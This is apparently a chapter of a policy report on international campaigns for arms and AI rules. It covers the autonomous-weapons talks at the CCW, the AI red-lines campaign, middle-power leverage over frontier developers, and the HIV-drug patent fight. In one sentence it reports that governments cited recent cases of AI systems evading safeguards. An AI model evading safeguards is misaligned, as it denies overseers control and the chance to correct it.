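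The ban on mines was also simple enough that a diplomat could explain it in one sentence and a journalist could tell whether a country had broken it. The cluster munitions treaty needed a long technical definition, but it still covered objects that inspectors could count in a warehouse. A rule on frontier AI would have to define a dangerous model, and developers' methods could change before governments ratified the definition.

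States could act alone under the landmine treaty, and AI campaigners may find this feature the hardest to reproduce. Canada had destroyed its own stock of 92,551 mines by the time it signed. Cambodia could clear its fields, and every cleared field saved lives there whether or not the United States ever joined. Each signature was therefore useful by itself, and the benefits could grow one country at a time. If a hundred governments without a frontier developer promised not to train frontier models, they would give up nothing and protect nobody, just as the nuclear ban asked its members to renounce weapons they did not have. To use the same approach for AI, campaigners would need to find something that those governments already control and that the developers want.

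## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Campaigners have spent thirteen years trying to repeat the landmine approach on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots formed in 2012 and launched publicly in London in April 2013, and it is the longest test so far of a transnational campaign on AI. It has to persuade many of the same governments as frontier AI campaigners do, and those governments have the same fear of falling behind a rival.

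An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited by the legal news service Jurist. An example would be a drone that flies to an area, picks out a vehicle that looks like a tank and dives on it without anyone approving the strike. A drone whose pilot chooses the target is not autonomous in this sense, no matter how much software helps to fly it.

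The campaign wants a two-tier treaty. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. They would have to keep all others under human control, for example by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Campaigners argue that software can't reliably tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, and that nobody may be answerable when it gets this wrong. They also object in principle to letting a machine decide to kill someone.

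Russia replies that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. This may be true in some settings, such as defending a ship against missiles, where a person would react too slowly. The two-tier design partly addresses this argument because it would allow such uses under human control.

### Talks since 2014

The campaign got its issue onto the international agenda quickly. In November 2013, seven months after the launch, members of the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and talks began in Geneva the next year. The CCW is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons. It looked like a promising place to start because its members had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies came to depend on them.

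But the CCW, which now has 128 members, decides by consensus. In 2016 the members set up a group of government experts, which agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. The 2021 review conference failed to agree on any step towards negotiating new law. In a press release published by UNA-UK, one of its British members, the campaign accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". The experts' 2022 report had no provisions on prohibiting or regulating the weapons, and Stop Killer Robots complained about the omission.

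In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, joined the head of the Red Cross in calling on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The next month, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told the convention's experts to keep working until 2026, but for only ten days a year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, according to a CCW report from the United Nations (2025). They could therefore discuss what a treaty might contain, but not negotiate one. The convention's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

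The experts finished their report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. It describes what counts as an autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with that law. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether people can predict, explain and trace what a weapon does.

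### Votes in the General Assembly

Campaigners and their allies also worked through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Its disarmament committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023, when 164 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 8 abstained. According to Stop Killer Robots, 161 states supported the resolution in 2024. In 2025 the vote was 156 to 5, again with 8 abstentions, according to the group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

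Support has been large but has not grown. The United States voted for the first resolution but against the 2025 one, and Russia opposed both.

These votes are also weaker evidence than they look, because the resolutions ask for little. In 2025 the Assembly's committee urged CCW members to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation". It did not start negotiations, or even arrange another round of informal talks like the one 96 states had attended in New York that May, so a government that preferred endless discussion could vote for the resolution.

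### How many governments want a treaty

By autumn 2026 the campaign had a core group like the one that led the landmine treaty. In September six governments hosted a forum in New York with the Red Cross, the UN human rights office, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers there called for negotiations to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

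In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a new CCW protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a tight schedule of 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

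Reports differ on how many states supported a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the November conference. According to Jurist, that count includes states that were only open to negotiating. The Guardian reported that more than 100 states were pushing for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

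The two figures probably measure different things. The figure of 98 describes positions during one week in Geneva, while a newspaper could fairly say "more than 100" from a running total of countries that have ever expressed support for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that the campaign had counted 130 such countries by August. That total must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 members, several of which oppose a treaty.

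In other counts, support shrinks as the request becomes more specific. The count of 50 states comes from the Guardian, via Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and the last count comes from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| What states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution, October 2026 | 163 |
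| A binding instrument, at any time up to August 2026 | 130 |
| A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, during the conference | 98 |
| Moving to negotiations, September 2026 | 76, of which 70 are CCW members |
| A strict negotiating mandate, 22 October 2026 | 50 |
| A one-year deadline, during the conference | About 12 |

Some of the 50 were not very firm either. France and Germany had joined the October call, but at the conference France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument", according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR.

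### What the opponents wanted

Russia had set out its position at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because the existing law of war already applies. He accepted that humans must control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

The United States was more willing to develop common standards, as long as they were voluntary. In September its delegate asked for several more years of detailed work on how existing law applies. At the conference the Americans proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

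China said the least. Its delegate supported developing rules within the convention and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept, a position compatible with almost any outcome. In earlier papers, China had proposed banning only weapons that are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by themselves. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all of these features, so such a ban would restrict China very little.

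Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Under a consensus rule, reluctant governments can let the most stubborn one block a proposal and take the blame. We therefore cannot know how many of these governments would have accepted a treaty mandate if Russia had given way.

### The review conference of November 2026

The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to start by objecting to the usual practice of letting observer organisations speak. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other states had to continue informally to get around its veto.

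Schialer's proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 had the backing of a clear majority early in the week. Løvold describes how the wording then weakened:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed to understand.
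- That night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still had the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but left open whether the result would bind anyone.
- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

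Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters kept making concessions because they feared leaving with nothing. That fear weakened their bargaining position, because Russia was content with no agreement and could wait while they competed to find wording it might accept.

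Under the final decision, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively. It also reports that Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss president of the conference sided with Nakamitsu, while the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a negotiating mandate.

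The change in the experts' mandate supports Nakamitsu's view. Under the 2023 mandate, they had to list elements that an instrument might contain, and now they have to write the instrument. If Russia or the United States changes its mind by 2028, a text will be ready. But this progress took three years, and both countries can still block a binding protocol at the end. The campaign is right about what matters most, since states are no more obliged to limit these weapons than before the conference. Guterres and the Red Cross had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

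### What the campaign has changed

Of the five levels of influence that Keck and Sikkink distinguish, the campaign has done best at shaping the international agenda. In 2009 disarmament professionals dismissed autonomous weapons as science fiction, but by 2014 diplomats were meeting to discuss them. Governments would probably have taken up the issue eventually even without the campaign, because armies were developing the technology and a UN human rights expert called for a moratorium in 2013. But governments rarely discuss a weapon before it has hurt anyone, and the timing suggests that the campaign brought the discussion forward by several years.

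The campaign has also had success with governments' **stated positions**. When it began, hardly any governments had a policy on autonomous weapons, and 130 have now supported binding rules. According to Stop Killer Robots, some of the governments that want negotiations have declared a military interest in such weapons, so they would be giving something up. Even Russia and the United States accepted the experts' text on human control. The campaign can take less credit for the American position, because a Pentagon policy from November 2012, months before the campaign's public launch, already required human judgement over the use of force.

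The campaign's effect on **procedures** is mixed. Campaigners have had years of access to the experts' meetings, and the General Assembly opened a second forum for discussion. Yet delegates settled the wording of the new mandate in private. One hostile state could restrict campaigners' access when it was most valuable, and Tallberg and colleagues linked such access to influence.

On **policy**, the campaign has not won the binding international rules it was set up to get. On **behaviour**, autonomous weapons are still being deployed. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently were already in use in some conflict zones, though not widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, went further, saying that such weapons were killing civilians and spreading to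 "bad actors". Both statements are hard to verify because a wrecked drone does not show whether a person chose its last target. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

The campaign may have made some armies more cautious, but the limited deployment of autonomous weapons has simpler explanations, such as software that mistakes one vehicle for another. Ukraine and Russia also have a strong reason to use more autonomy, because each side jams the radio link between the other's drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack without a pilot is much harder to stop.

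Because of this, the long stay in a consensus forum hurt the campaign. In 2013 a ban would have required armies to give up something they did not have, as the ban on blinding lasers did. By 2026 some of them had seen in combat what autonomy could do for them. The forum did not cause that change, but its thirteen years of slow talks took up the period when armies would have had the least to give up.

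### Leaving the convention

Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue to an assembly "where their voices will be heard", and Løvold drew a similar conclusion. Supporters of a treaty could hold their own conference, as the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns did after leaving this convention, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, as it did for nuclear weapons.

Stop Killer Robots also points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a state can send the UN secretary-general a written proposal for a new protocol. If a majority of members (65 or more) agree, a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. The 70 members that wanted negotiations in September would be enough, and Panama has already suggested exploring this option. However, Article 8 also requires states to adopt any new protocol in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in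 1980. Negotiations could therefore start without Russia's consent, but Russia might still be able to veto the resulting protocol.

Some states that want negotiations may not want to hold them without the great powers. South Africa belonged to the core group for the landmine treaty, but in September its delegate warned that moving the discussion outside the convention could deepen divisions. India, South Korea and Russia also wanted to keep the work there. South Africa may change its position after November, since it had also said that more talks without a negotiating mandate would be hard to justify.

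Even with enough willing states, an outside treaty would probably achieve less than the landmine treaty did. Autonomous weapons are likely to matter far more to armies than mines do, and are becoming more valuable. The countries most willing to renounce them would mostly be those with the least use for them. Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty once they feared an invasion. A member of a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be tempted to leave if its enemy's drones no longer needed pilots.

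Much of the technology is also ordinary software. A program that recognises tanks is similar to one that recognises delivery vans, and a software update could quickly make a piloted drone autonomous. A country that destroyed its stock of mines could need years to replace it, but one that gave up autonomous weapons might keep the aircraft, the cameras and most of the code. Companies also sell these components to civilian customers, so states would object to banning them. India has already asked that rules not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses.

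States have to define an autonomous weapon by how people use it. Since around 1980, ships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few governments want to ban those. The experts took until 2026 to agree on a description of autonomous weapons, which the American delegate praised for being flexible. Flexible wording helps diplomats agree, but it also lets armies argue that a particular weapon falls outside the rule. The campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people would be easier to explain to the public, but many drones can attack both vehicles and people.

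Verification may be the hardest problem. Inspectors can count mines, but they can't tell by examining a drone from outside whether it needs a person's approval before it attacks. States could require weapons to keep tamper-proof records of who authorised each strike, but armies would be reluctant to show them to foreigners during a war. The September text would have helped a little more with verification if its drafters had kept the reference to traceability.

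An outside treaty could still stop its members from buying or exporting the weapons, and manufacturers that sell to many countries might avoid designs that members could not buy. It could also put pressure on allies that have to fight alongside members. Its effect would depend on which states joined. A treaty that included Germany, France and Italy would affect far more production than one without them.

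Supporters of a treaty could find out how many states are serious about negotiating one without first organising a rival conference. Under Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN secretary-general would have to write to all 128 member governments and ask whether they agree to negotiate. Each government would answer for itself, and Russia could not block the question.

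## Which states and forums could carry rules for frontier AI

Governments have not opened negotiations on a frontier AI treaty. But by autumn 2026 some had begun to resemble the core groups behind the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, with Norway and Canada again among the leaders. Campaigners had spent the previous year asking for something similar.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Red lines are proposed international prohibitions on particular AI uses or behaviours. CeSIA and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red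 lines' on AI*. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists over 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations.

Unusually for a campaign on AI, the signatories include people close to the developers in both leading countries. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security signed, as did several senior professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large models. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch.

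The organisers left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats and gave only examples. One is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which the American and Chinese presidents had already accepted in principle in 2024. Another is a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission. Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, but it let governments welcome the idea without accepting any particular limit.

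Some limits would be much easier to write than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article supporting the campaign, points out that self-replication involves identifiable actions, whereas "power-seeking" might include giving a persuasive answer. The article would also require developers to prove before release that a system will not cross a red line, but concedes that they probably can't do this for many current language models. Applied strictly, that requirement would keep most frontier models off the market. This is much closer to a moratorium than the campaign suggests when it calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree.

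### What governments did before the deadline

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The first signatories included Germany, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 leaders as signatories within days. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22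 September.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited some of the other leaders by text message. Canada's Mark Carney replied within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Carney had his own proposal for a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The leaders and their aides described the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving its stock market and economic growth.

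On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened governments and companies. Nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several smaller developers. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026).

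The September leaders had asked for mandatory testing. In Paris, developers promised only to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", and the signatories set no shared limit on risk. But the Paris text goes further in one respect, because developers promised to have ways of shutting models down during training and internal use, as well as after release.

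The Paris text also divided the campaigners. CeSIA said that it lacked means of enforcement. But *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists AI Safety Connect, which had joined CeSIA in September to urge governments to negotiate thresholds. The two organisations still want much the same thing, but a government can now cite one to counter the other.

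The UN and Barbados then held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave states a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's formal call to action focused on investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes Guterres as asking states to begin discussions, which shows how far they were from an agreement five weeks before the campaign's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold states to his one-year deadline.

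The red-lines campaign had hoped that by now the General Assembly would have invited negotiations or a group of willing states would have launched them. The September call comes closest to the second outcome, but its signatories agreed only to explore the idea of an institution. The AI group lacks the clear aim and deadline that came with Canada's landmine invitation.

Still, the issue has risen quickly. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). It is hard to say how much of this the campaign caused. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries, and officials from Canada, Denmark, Singapore and the EU took part before their leaders signed the September call. But campaigners tend to invite governments that are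 already interested. The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems evading safeguards, and warnings from scientists and executives. The campaign may have supplied some of the ideas, such as thresholds and verification, to governments that were already alarmed.

### Where the rules could be made

The September group could take its proposals to several existing forums, and campaigners have some access to all of them.

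| Forum | Who decides | What civil society may do | What has come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | The host sets the agenda, and each government chooses whether to sign | Speak on panels and hold side events, as far as the host allows | Voluntary declarations and company promises |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | UN members discuss but do not negotiate rules; independent experts write the panel's reports | Take part in the Dialogue and send proposals | A first meeting and a preliminary report |
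| UN Human Rights Council | 47 elected states, by majority if necessary | Accredited groups can speak and submit statements | Non-binding resolutions and reports |
| Council of Europe convention | The states that join it | Observe meetings of the parties, under rules the parties set | A binding treaty on AI and human rights |

**The AI summits** have attracted the most powerful participants. At Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds for severe risks, and 20 technology organisations made a similar promise. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but it focused on access to AI and, like the Seoul commitments, was not binding.

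*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but rarely let it help set the agenda or make decisions. At its summit, India accredited civil society sessions and admitted the public, but barred civil society on the day its prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues have an interest in making this complaint because they work for organisations that want a larger role, but the exclusion in India is strong evidence for it.

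The summits also have no permanent secretariat and no procedure for checking whether anyone kept the previous year's promises. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The UAE had announced that it would co-host the Geneva summit and then hold the 2028 one, but nobody had confirmed this when the last summit ended. Campaigners cannot easily plan for a summit two years away if they don't know who will set its agenda.

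**The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is open to every member state. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. At the first meeting, Guterres proposed a child safety pledge that would require developers to show that systems accessible to children were safe. The Dialogue's partner, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". Governments can cite that warning, but the panel has no power to make rules.

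The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, says that its 2023 proposal for an international panel informed the recommendations that led to the UN's panel (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). That may be true, but many academics were also proposing an AI version of the UN's climate science panel, so the UN would probably have set up a similar panel without any one of these proposals.

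**The Human Rights Council** has heard the clearest official support for red lines. On 7 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to agree on common limits and establish independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported. He addressed both the countries that host AI companies and those in the companies' supply chains. The Council can pass resolutions without unanimous consent, so it is a more promising place to get a text adopted than the weapons convention in Geneva. But its resolutions do not bind states, and the United States stopped taking part in its work in 2025.

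**The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI**, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of these with binding rules. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, and it let other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, join the negotiations. In 2023, because the United States insisted, the negotiators moved the drafting into a group that excluded NGOs, though NGOs could still attend the plenary meetings.

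The resulting treaty would do little about frontier AI. It mainly covers what public authorities do with AI, leaves each country considerable freedom in how it deals with companies, and exempts national security. It only requires countries to assess whether they need a moratorium on AI that violates human rights, though supporters of red lines sometimes say it includes one.

In CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*, Federica Marconi of Italy's Institute of International Affairs suggests that governments can bring campaigners closer to the drafting by including civil society in their advisory bodies and official delegations, though she says that taking part does not guarantee influence. A Norwegian or Canadian delegation could do this without asking other states to change their rules. This approach would favour experts whom those governments already trust, so groups from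 poorer countries would need someone to bring them in too.

### Why a treaty needs the builders

Most of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, neither of which has joined the September group. In a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total computing power in March 2025, China 15 per cent and all other countries about 10 per cent. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered at most about a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and companies have built a great deal since. Investment is similarly uneven. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined.

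If every country except the United States and China joined a treaty and enforced it perfectly on the computers within its borders, the treaty would cover about a tenth of the computing power on those figures. In the formula for a campaign's effect, that share limits the result however many governments sign. The true share could be smaller, because American companies own some of the data centres abroad and could move the riskiest work home. It could be larger if the treaty applied to what companies sell as well as to where they train.

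Kerry and colleagues argue that rules for military AI have to involve the United States and China, because no broader consensus is possible without them. The same is probably true of any limit on training frontier models. Other governments still have some power, because they control several things that the developers want.

### What middle powers control

A middle power is a country that has real economic or diplomatic influence but cannot dictate terms to the United States or China. Examples include Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

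**Customers** are their most usable leverage. A group including the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could refuse to let companies sell models that had not passed an independent test. Developers would lose a lot of revenue by staying away, and testing a model once for all these markets would cost them less than meeting a different rule in each. But a developer can hold back products from a difficult market, as Meta did with some of its models in the EU in 2024. Local businesses would then complain to their own government. A sales rule is also hard to apply to models that companies use only internally, or whose weights anyone can download.

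**The chip supply chain** is the only source of direct leverage over training. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI processors, two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory inside them, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment. If these countries made their exports conditional on safety rules, even American developers that didn't comply would eventually run short of new chips.

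They are very unlikely to do so. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some legal control over their export, and several of these countries depend on the United States for their defence. The Dutch government has already restricted ASML's sales to China, but at American urging. Taiwan is not a UN member and could not simply join a UN treaty. Existing data centres would also keep running, so cutting off supplies would take effect slowly, while retaliation could come at once.

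Countries that host **data centres** also have some power, because developers need electricity and land. A host could require operators to report large training runs and admit inspectors. The UAE, which signed the September call, is building a huge AI campus with American companies, but its plans depend on chips that the US government must approve for export. A developer that dislikes one country's conditions can also look for another host, so hosts would have to agree on common terms even though they are competing for the same investment.

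**Joint purchasing** would be the easiest option to start, since governments can set conditions for their own contracts without a treaty. The red-lines campaign suggested including shared risk thresholds in public procurement. Ministries, hospitals and armies in twenty countries could agree to buy only from developers that accept outside evaluators and report serious incidents. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of processors for countries that can't afford their own, and the governments paying for those pools could set similar conditions. But government contracts provide only part of a developer's income, and a developer would hardly give up a lead over a competitor to keep them.

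### Whether a coalition would be worth having

Middle powers have more influence when they use these levers together. A developer can ignore a request from Norway for an evaluation, but it would find it harder to ignore the same request from the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan. Members of such a coalition would also gain benefits such as trained evaluators and early warning of incidents, even if the United States never joined. Joint action therefore partly addresses the problem that a country unable to build frontier models offers nothing by promising not to build them.

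Companies may be easier to bring into an agreement than the US government. In the Paris declaration, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted commitments that their own government had not signed. A landmine manufacturer could hardly have made such commitments on behalf of the American army. But Google and Meta did not sign, and the companies that did would be under pressure to leave if keeping their promises put them behind competitors.

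A coalition could also prepare for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Chesterman makes a similar argument from history, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, though he counts the ozone treaty as a case of swift action. If these arguments are right, governments that already have draft rules, a working definition of a dangerous model and some experienced inspectors could achieve in months what would otherwise take years. However, if Washington and Beijing act only after a severe crisis, the rules might come too late to prevent the harm it causes.

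The objection is that such a coalition would mostly bind countries that don't build frontier AI. Its members would face delayed products, lost data centres and American anger, while the largest training runs continued elsewhere. Their leaders could also claim to have acted on AI, which might relieve the public pressure on them to confront the United States. And a coalition that depends on American chips and protection may back down as soon as Washington objects.

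This objection is strong against a treaty that asks middle powers only to restrain their own developers. It is weaker against an agreement on what they will buy and what they will allow companies to sell or do on their territory, because American and Chinese companies would have to meet those terms to do business there. Such an agreement could realistically lead to more testing and incident reporting. It could not stop a company in California from training a more dangerous model for its own use, unless the chip-producing countries took a risk that none of them has shown signs of taking.

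Britain may give the middle powers their best chance to bring the United States and China into the discussion. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both countries. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block an agreement. The middle powers would therefore bargain from a stronger position if they had already agreed what they would do together if that happened.

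## Campaigns against powerful industries: medicines, tobacco and fossil fuels

Any government that considers binding rules for frontier AI will be lobbied by companies with far more money than campaigners. Some earlier campaigners beat industries with the same advantage. They helped cut the price of HIV treatment in poor countries from over $10,000 a year to a few hundred dollars, and helped secure a tobacco control treaty despite the industry's opposition. Campaigns against oil and plastics producers have achieved much less.

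### How drug companies won the patent rules

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years. Until the 1990s many poorer countries, including India, did not grant patents on the medicines themselves, so local firms could legally make generics, which are copies of drugs that other companies developed.

American drug companies wanted to end this. They had little hope of succeeding in the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries had a majority, so they worked to move the subject into trade talks. There the United States could offer access to its market in exchange for stricter patent laws. In 1986 the heads of twelve corporations, four of them drug makers, formed a committee to press for the move.

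They got most of what they wanted in the 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which every member of the new World Trade Organization had to accept. *The International Regulation of Intellectual Property* (Sell, 2010) describes the domestic changes TRIPS required as profound and costly. All but the least developed countries had to have the new laws in place by 2005.

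A few years later, campaigners for access to medicines used much the same methods against the companies. *Using Ideas Strategically* (Sell and Prakash 2004) compares the two networks and rejects the usual contrast between businesses that pursue interests and NGOs that pursue principles. Both networks had interests and principles, and both used a crisis to get attention, framed the problem to suit their remedy, and built alliances with governments. The companies used American worries about foreign competition, called copying "piracy", and promised that patents would bring investment and growth. The NGOs used the AIDS epidemic and argued that patents were keeping people from life-saving drugs.

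If both sides used the same methods, the methods alone can't explain why the companies won in 1994 and the NGOs made gains in 2001. Circumstances must have mattered too, and of these the price of the drugs changed most.

### The campaign for HIV drugs

In the mid-1990s, combinations of antiretroviral drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into one that people could live with for decades. Treatment cost more than $10,000 a year, and most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa.

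Drug companies often charge less in poorer countries, but they did not do so for AIDS drugs. Kapstein and Busby's *Making Markets for Merit Goods* explains that the companies doubted that poor countries were a market at any price, and feared that traders would resell cheap pills in rich countries. Many aid officials also thought treatment would not work in Africa. In 2001 Andrew Natsios, the head of the American aid agency, told Congress that many Africans did not use clocks and so could not take pills on schedule. Brazil had been treating patients since 1997, partly with locally made generics, and the charity Partners in Health was already treating people in rural Haiti.

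In 1997 South Africa passed a law that let the government seek cheaper drugs by buying a company's own product in a country where it cost less, or by issuing a compulsory licence, which allows another firm to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. The drug companies' association sued, and the United States and the European Union pressed South Africa to repeal the law.

American AIDS activists then targeted their own government. In June 1999, members of the protest group ACT UP disrupted events in Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign, and within months the US government had eased its pressure on South Africa. This was a case of the boomerang pattern in which the United States was the target. South Africans could not vote in US elections, but their American allies could embarrass a presidential candidate.

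In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian generics company, offered the three-drug combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year, and to governments for $600. The South African case came to court the next month. The judge let the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, join the case and submit evidence. The companies now had to defend their prices in public while Cipla was offering a much cheaper version, and even *The Wall Street Journal* showed some sympathy for their critics. The companies dropped the case in April.

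The new price also meant that it was no longer absurd for campaigners to ask donors to pay for the drugs. Drugs for a million people would have cost over $10 billion a year at the old price, but $350 million at Cipla's. Even that required a large increase from rich countries, which were then spending less than $200 million a year on AIDS in the developing world.

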